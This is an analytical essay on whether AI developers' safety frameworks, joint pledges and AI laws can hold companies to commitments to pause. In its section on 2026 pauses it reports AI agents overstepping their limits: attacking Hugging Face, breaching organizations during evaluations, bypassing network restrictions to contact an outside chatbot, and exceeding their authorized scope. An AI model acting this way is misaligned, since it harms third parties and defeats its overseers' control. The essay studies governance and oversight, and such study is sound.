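All such records look better than they should because rules that survived are overrepresented in them. Suppose countries adopt 100 strict rules, and 50 of them never come under much pressure. Of those 50, 45 survive. Governments are strongly tempted to break the other 50, and only ten survive. Of the 55 surviving rules, 82% never came under much pressure. Someone who studied them later might credit their voting procedures for a success that mostly reflected luck or how easy the rules were to keep.

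Debt rules and treaties have sometimes failed to hold governments to their commitments. In 2003, EU finance ministers suspended disciplinary proceedings against France and Germany, which had exceeded the common deficit limit. The penalty depended on governments that didn't want to impose it. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases when it was far from meeting its target, and the protocol's penalty depended on a member's willingness to stay.

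Successes are more informative when someone powerful wanted to break the rule and couldn't, as when the German court blocked the €60 billion transfer. By the same standard, a developer's unbroken promise to pause is very weak evidence that the promise will hold if none of its models has come near the threshold.

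## The record of AI developers' own safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a document that names thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that should apply when a model reaches them. All three companies have since loosened at least part of their documents. Some of their models have begun to reach the thresholds, so the companies are now under pressure to weaken their commitments.

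### Who can change a framework

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Who proposes a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified, but an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals | Not specified |
| Who approves it | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's leadership, whose decisions the board can reverse | Not specified, though internal councils review responses to dangerous capabilities |
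| What stays in force meanwhile | The current version | The current version | The current version |
| Who outside management can object | The trust, which elects most of the board | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board, and its safety committee | Nobody with a formal role |

Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (an employee who oversees the policy) are the only people who propose changes, which makes them jointly the agenda setter. The policy doesn't require a board supermajority, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

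Anthropic removed the pause pledge from its policy in February 2026. A director or trustee who wanted to restore it would have to persuade the two executives to propose the change.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, so they would not lose money from a pause, but they have no vote on changes to the policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, the trust can elect and remove directors who will hold a majority of the board's authorized seats. This power does not let it dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

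The right to fill most of a board's seats may not give a majority of the votes if a seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a seven-seat board in early October. The trust had the right to fill four seats, but one of those was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties. If the chief executive had proposed loosening a threshold and the six directors had split along those lines, the chief executive would also have decided the vote. With the vacant seat filled, the trust's directors could have blocked the change by four votes to three.

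The trust does have a veto when Anthropic might use a rival's conduct as an excuse. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining why it considers the risks of its models justified. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and so could influence whether the veto applies.

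Anthropic gave the trust further powers in April 2026. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. This makes it harder for the company to pick reviewers who will favor it, although the reviewers can only comment.

### How secure the trust is

The trust's directors are a weaker safeguard if others can remove the trust's powers. Before the share sale, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, according to loops. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, and loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them.

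The planned share structure gives the seven founders a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. This vote does not cover the trust's directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share, and that the share disappears once the company holding it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the public's votes. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that the board will later divide into three groups with three-year terms, which would slow a takeover by new shareholders.

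These rules protect Anthropic's promises from newcomers who never wanted them, but much less from the founders' own temptation to abandon them. The founders were in charge both when Anthropic made its pause pledge and when it removed the pledge. Like the founder in the earlier example, they could withdraw a commitment as easily as make it.

The trust is more vulnerable to turnover. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. Those who left include Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher. The current trustees are Shah, who runs a global health organization, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be unfair to trustees who are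 used to weighing public risks, but they will depend on others to tell them whether a test result is convincing.

### OpenAI's committee and foundation

At OpenAI, the people who would be harmed by a delay have more formal control over the rules. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

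OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made it independent of management that September. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promised that the committee would approve an "integrated" framework for model launches. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee only oversight, so it is unclear whether leadership needs the committee's consent to loosen one of the framework's thresholds.

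The safety committee has a stronger power over individual releases. It can require additional safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee became part of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who therefore have a reason to object if the company ignores the terms.

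So a looser framework would not remove the committee's power to stop a dangerous model. But the committee must choose to use that power, which makes it easier to neglect than a rule that applies by default. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation and the company had almost the same directors. If those directors saw a release as essential to the company, the foundation might not be much harder to persuade than the company's board.

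Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation. Its framework names internal councils that review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous capability, but it sets out no voting procedure for changing the framework. DeepMind's managers answer to its parent company, Alphabet, so outsiders can complain about a change but have no formal way to stop it.

### What the companies changed

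The four reasons for revision are temptation, new information, a rival's conduct and a change in who decides. The table lists the main revisions in order, with the reason that seems to fit each one best. These reasons are judgements, because the companies rarely say that temptation led them to revise.

| Revision | Main change | Reason that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Less frequent tests, and no automatic safeguards when a model can operate and copy itself autonomously | New information, possibly mixed with temptation |
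| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A pause becomes one possible response, and some safeguards may depend on what other developers do | Rivals' conduct |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rivals' conduct |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The next security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Claimed reassessment, but temptation is plausible |
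| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New thresholds for harmful manipulation and more attention to AI systems that resist control | New information |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The unconditional pause pledge disappears | Rivals' conduct |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A narrower reading of the threshold for automated AI research | Claimed clarification, but temptation is plausible |

None of these revisions clearly came from new people taking over. Anthropic and OpenAI each had the same chief executive when they adopted their first frameworks and when they revised them.

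Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but relaxed many details. Anthropic (2026) admits in its account of the revision that it completed one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. It also failed to design some tests around a required safety margin, and the new version replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

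Anthropic had reasonable arguments for both changes. It found that frequent deadlines encouraged rushed tests, and that the science of testing was too immature to support an exact margin. An independent body might well have agreed. But Anthropic itself decided that the requirements it had missed were badly designed, so outsiders had to trust its explanation.

Anthropic's changelog lists 11 changes for October 2024. On a rough reading, three add duties, six give the company more room and two do neither. One of the additions is a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. This count cannot show whether the policy became weaker overall, because one threshold may matter more than several rules about testing. Like the comparisons in *Silent Revision*, it also cannot show motive.

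The timing of the May 2025 change is more suspicious. Anthropic changed its policy so that its next security standard, ASL-3, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for foreign states. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and put the standard into effect.

Anthropic said the biological threat involved many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a technique for bypassing safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. This may be correct, but Anthropic presumably knew most of it when it wrote the standard, and what had changed since then was that it would soon bear the burden of complying.

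### Clauses about rivals

Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take further steps such as more precise testing. Under the February 2025 version, its response "may involve" a hold. That version also presented some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and made Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones.

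OpenAI added a more precise clause two months later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable safety measures. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

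This escape clause depends on a public event, a rival's release, which OpenAI could not easily invent. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether its own adjustment adds much risk.

Anthropic's version 3.0 changed the default more radically than OpenAI's clause did. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless a rival triggers the clause, whereas Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic's relevant commitments cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

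| Situation when Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model | Duty to delay |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Yes, until its safety measures match theirs |
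| At least one competitor is close behind and lacks strong safety measures | No |
| It cannot tell what its competitors are doing | Only if its best judgement puts it in one of the first two situations |

The word "every" makes the second duty hard to trigger. Suppose four competitors have such models, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safety measures. The chance that all four do is about 41%. If Anthropic can get strong evidence about a careful competitor only half the time, the chance that it has such evidence for all four falls to under 3%. These numbers are illustrative, but secrecy can keep the duty from applying even when most companies are careful.

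Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other situations. That clarifies its discretion without limiting it.

### A threshold that is hard to define

The first two duties in the table depend on the threshold for automated AI research, so changing its definition can change both duties. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. The threshold is now met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the research.

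Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold increase.

In July, Anthropic decided how its threshold applies when AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of three without AI tools, but the tools keep it at a factor of nine. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, but the total rate is no faster than before, so under the new wording the threshold has not been crossed.

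The clarification is defensible because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and steady progress does not fit that description. But it postpones both the duties to delay and a requirement for external review when a report on highly capable models has important redactions. Meanwhile, Claude's role in building its successors is growing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a critic's list that includes Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

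The same document therefore contains both a safeguard and the definition that determines when it applies. Anthropic's executives can combine several issues in one proposal, as the chair can in Ali and colleagues' model, and the board may find it hard to see how a technical edit to one affects the others.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies version 3.0 by arguing that the public cares about the danger from the whole industry, and that one company's pause might increase that danger. It says that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

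The argument is strongest for a long pause by a company whose rivals are close and careless. It is weaker for a pause of a few weeks, because the company could still study advanced models and influence others afterwards. The argument also assumes that a pause would not persuade customers, employees or governments to demand more from rivals. An unconditional pledge may be a bad response to careless competition, but some lone pauses could still be useful.

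Critics object more to when the condition was added than to the condition itself. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, one reader calls the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argues that the company could have made its promise conditional from the start. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, though it would have lost some trust by including the exception then.

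Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the pledge and added a clause releasing the company if careless rivals began to set the pace. Its best defence is that, if it already knew it would not pause alone, announcing this in February was more honest than waiting to break the pledge when a dangerous model was ready.

Barro and Gordon's account of reputation supports part of this defence, since outsiders should never have fully believed a pledge that required such a large sacrifice. Anthropic has replaced it with public goals that it expects to achieve. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one success: in October, the company completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early. Keeping promises that require so little sacrifice is little evidence of whether the company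 would pause if that meant losing its lead.

A policy that reveals danger without requiring a pause has some benefit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that a Risk Report can signal that Anthropic considers the industry's risks unacceptable even when Anthropic itself goes ahead. That could help governments act, but outsiders would be learning about a risk that the company had already decided to take.

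Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics in October by listing costly decisions the company had made. Mowshowitz reports that they included delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological information very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He agrees that the decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but not that its policy would have compelled it to do so if management had preferred otherwise.

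### The pauses of 2026

The companies also paused their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI describes its August training pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its account of preparing the GPT-6 Astra model for release. Anthropic describes its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

| Restraint | What came before it | Closest rule | Most likely source of the decision |
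|---|---|---|---|
| In August, OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks | A Critical model needs safeguards during development | A rule, applied by management |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face | No rule that set this response | Management's discretion |
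| Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organizations during evaluations | Freedom to pause under any circumstances | Management's discretion |
| In September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had bypassed internet restrictions | No rule that set this response | Management's discretion |
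| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Safeguards must be sufficient before release | Management or the safety committee, applying a rule |

The August restriction on Astra is the clearest case in which a threshold mattered. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, regardless of the company's plans for the model. OpenAI still began releasing Astra in early September, with limits on access to its most dangerous abilities. This is a better result than if the company had redefined the threshold when the model reached it.

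The other pauses mostly followed incidents. Capability thresholds are meant to take effect before anything goes wrong, but OpenAI's two-week pause came after its agents had attacked another company. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported both the pause and plans to revise the framework. The revision is probably based on new information, because the attack exposed risks that the old rules had not handled.

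By then, pausing may also have been in OpenAI's interest, because another attack could have led to lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. If continuing would have hurt OpenAI more than pausing, the decision was sensible, but it does not show that OpenAI would pause when continuing served its interests better. Anthropic's pause is ambiguous in the same way.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) attributes the pause to an agent that slipped past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead links it to earlier incidents involving US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when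 it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but there was no published test that an outsider could apply. Management therefore controlled both when the pause began and when it would end.

These pauses count against the strongest version of the argument that a careful developer cannot stop alone. OpenAI released Astra soon after its two-week training pause, so a short delay did not force it out of the competition. But Anthropic was restricting its own work at around the same time, and neither company had to hold back for a year while a careless rival moved ahead.

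The shelved release is the most informative case because OpenAI had a product, a planned date and therefore an obvious reason to continue. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) attributed the decision to safety tests. A model that exceeds its authorized scope may fail the framework's requirement for sufficient safeguards. The safety committee had the power to stop the release, but management could have reached the same decision without it.

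OpenAI could help outsiders tell these possibilities apart by publishing the advisory group's recommendation, leadership's response and any vote by the safety committee, much as the Federal Reserve publishes dissents. Anthropic could do the same when it asks its trust to approve a Risk Report. A published refusal would show that someone outside management can stop a model that management wants to release.

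## The record of joint pledges and AI laws

A company may find it harder to abandon a promise it made jointly with rivals, or one the law requires it to keep. AI developers have signed two broad pledges since 2024, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws covering the most capable models. But these pledges and laws mostly let each developer choose its own threshold.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Who can change the threshold | What holds if talks fail | Cost of leaving or breaking it | Who checks |
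|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Each company | Each company's own framework | Reputation | Nobody in particular |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies | It has no threshold | Each company's own controls | Reputation | An evaluator the company chooses |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers that offer very large models in the EU | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | The act as it stands | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or removal from the market | The Commission |
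| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers | The developer | The law and the developer's latest framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Large developers | The developer | The law and the developer's latest framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | A state office and the attorney general |

### What the Seoul signatories delivered

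In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds, it promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model.

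The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. All 12 were Seoul signatories, so the other eight of the 20 signatories were late or had ignored the promise. One of the 12, Elon Musk's company xAI, had published only a draft, and it missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

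Nobody was responsible for judging whether companies kept their commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report only weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied it, and the matter ended there without a ruling. Nor did anyone rule on whether the commitments allowed Anthropic to drop its pause pledge in 2026. Anthropic itself had said at the time of the Paris summit that governments needed to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans.

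The companies mostly kept the part of the promise that took little effort, had a deadline and was easy to check. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to assess, because each company can change its threshold before a model reaches it.

### Letting evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

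Anthropic committed only to the first step, admitting outside evaluators, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that their access would be permanent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would also admit evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay but thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about dangers that arise inside a company, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

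Employees also called for restraint, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". A letter can't bind a company, but its signatories can refuse to work on a model or leave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if they are sincere, pressure from candidates only works for practices they can observe.

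By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed agreements with evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes those at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
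| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Company's control over publication | It cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
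| Evaluator's reply | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If OpenAI confirmed every harmless statement and refused to confirm embarrassing ones, readers would learn to treat a refusal as a bad sign. This protection weakens if OpenAI often has genuine secrets to keep.

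OpenAI signed similar agreements with METR and two other evaluators, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz approves of all four choices but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI connected the agreements with the White House Accord, signed later that month, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Unless the pilot leads to fuller access, OpenAI will have replaced its promise with a weaker one in about two months, not just delayed keeping it.

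Embedded evaluators make breaches harder to hide, which a self-enforcing pause between rivals requires. But they can't stop a release or keep a company from changing its threshold. The companies also choose their evaluators, though a law could assign them instead. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. Its less privileged evaluators still need its approval to publish.

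### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent outside evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

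The board committee is potentially the most useful layer, because it gives somebody outside management a continuing duty. It adds little at OpenAI, which already had a safety committee with the power to halt releases. It could add much more at Google, whose framework gives nobody outside management a formal role. But a committee that must make sure problems are fixed needs a standard for what counts as a problem, and the Accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

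Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to meet and develop common standards, but if those meetings fail, each company keeps whatever controls it has. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislation could give the outside assessments legal force, but to require a pause it would also have to set a threshold that triggers one.

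### Europe's duties and fines

The EU AI Act is already legally binding. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can revise this threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

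This figure determines which developers have duties, but not when they must pause. The Commission published the details in July 2025 in a code of practice drafted by independent experts. Developers that sign the safety chapter define levels of risk for their models, explain which levels they would accept, and promise to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. They must also give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and any later versions, with explanations of the changes. In most cases they need outside evaluators.

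The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act and show by other means that it complies. Companies that stayed out of the Seoul commitments had no such obligation under them.

The Commission can fine a developer of these models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. If it thought the Commission had a 50% chance of discovering a breach, the expected fine would be at most €300 million, which would not be enough on its own to make it keep to a pause that cost €1 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost the developer far more.

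European officials therefore have some power over a developer that sets an absurdly loose threshold. In a borderline case, they would have to argue with a company that knows much more about its model than they do. The officials gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to say how firmly they will use it.

### Laws that enforce the developer's own promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more openly on the developer's own judgement. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do about it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

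This makes it unlawful for a developer to break a published promise, but the developer can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wants to release a dangerous model can therefore loosen its threshold first and then comply with the looser one. Having to publish its reasons will expose the company to criticism but will not stop it from making the change.

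Enforcement may also encourage developers to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Companies have an innocent reason to do this, since lawyers prefer precise duties to broad aims. Still, a court would not necessarily enforce the more ambitious document.

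New York's RAISE Act now takes much the same approach. According to Lawfare, both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is meant to spare small companies, although startups dispute that it does. It also lets a well-funded laboratory with few customers avoid the main duties, however capable its models are.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits. The Decoder lists it with the California and New York measures among the transparency bills that Anthropic supported. An audit can show whether a developer ran the tests it described. But if the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, the developer can pass with a threshold that is far too loose.

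By June 2026, Amodei wanted more than transparency. The Decoder reports that he called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation authorities inspect aircraft before they fly. His five principles of November include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Both proposals would let someone other than the developer decide when it must slow down. They were still proposals at the end of November.

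States can also sue developers after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company. Large damages could deter a company much more than SB 53's fines. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from such liability, but he also thinks liability is not enough on its own. Liability deters a developer less if the damages from a catastrophe would exceed what it could pay.

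### When legislatures renegotiate

New York's legislature originally chose a standard that developers could not rewrite. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after lawmakers agreed to change it.

| | Bill of June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban, but the developer must follow its own framework |
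| Highest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date when the law takes effect.

Hochul's position resembled that of a chair making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Without her signature, New York would have had no law unless two thirds of both chambers voted to override her veto, so supporters of the stricter bill had reason to accept almost any version they thought better than no law. Because the original ban had never taken effect, the episode is better evidence of how hard a strict commitment is to adopt than of how long one would last.

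The EU's decision to postpone part of its AI Act is a better test, because the postponed duties were already law. From 2 August 2026, the act would have regulated "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices would have followed a year later. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly on the grounds that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

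If Parliament and the member governments had not agreed on the delay before August, the original duties would have applied. That default should have favoured those who wanted to keep the deadline, but few of those voting wanted companies to face duties without the standards. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It moved the first set of duties to December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

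The missing standards were a respectable reason for the delay. The EU could have allowed for this in the original law by starting the duties a fixed time after the standards were ready, and the Commission's proposal included such a link. But the standards were late partly because the EU had allowed too little time for them, and governments were also under pressure to lighten the burden on European companies. The companies that had put off their preparations guessed correctly, and they may put them off again before the new dates.

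The postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. A promise may be easier to postpone before companies have changed their behaviour to comply.

American state laws face a different threat, since Congress could override them. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws failed to find even 50 votes for it in the Senate in 2025, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* expected later attempts to need 60. The 60-vote requirement protects existing state laws, but it makes a strict federal law just as hard to pass, so it doesn't help where no rule exists.

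In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that a federal safety law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with one national standard, opponents of regulation could later weaken the rules everywhere by winning a single vote.

### Whether rivals may agree to pause

Developers could agree on a pause without waiting for Congress, but competition law makes this risky. American and European law both prohibit rivals from agreeing to restrict competition. A joint decision to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit supply, and customers could sue over it.

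A good motive may not protect a joint pledge from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful, and said in effect that only Congress could make such an exception to the law.

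Informal government approval would not solve the problem either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that officials had known of and encouraged their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The president's signature on the White House Accord would therefore probably not protect its signatories if they used their meetings to agree on release dates.

European regulators have punished companies for jointly holding back technology. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. A joint safety pause by AI developers is supposed to protect the public, which the carmakers' agreement harmed, but a court would have to distinguish between the two. A pause could also give today's leading developers time to entrench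 themselves.

Competition law lets a developer pause alone, and it usually lets rivals share safety research or develop common tests. An agreed date for stopping is more open to legal challenge than any of these, but two developers need one if each has promised to pause only once the other does.

A legislature could remove the obstacle by requiring the pause or exempting it from competition law. The US Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence for certain voluntary agreements made under government supervision. Outlook India notes that Amodei's plan for common limits includes government involvement where necessary. Government involvement would make a joint pause more likely to be lawful, but the companies would then also depend on officials who might be tempted to end it early. No court has yet decided how competition law applies to a joint pause by AI developers.

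### Commitments built into chips

All these arrangements can fail if someone with the power to change or enforce a rule no longer wants it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which would build some rules into the chips that train AI models.

Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, which would see the instructions and data going in and out and could block a prohibited training run. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Rival states would not have to trust one another's engineers, because the design would be open to inspection.

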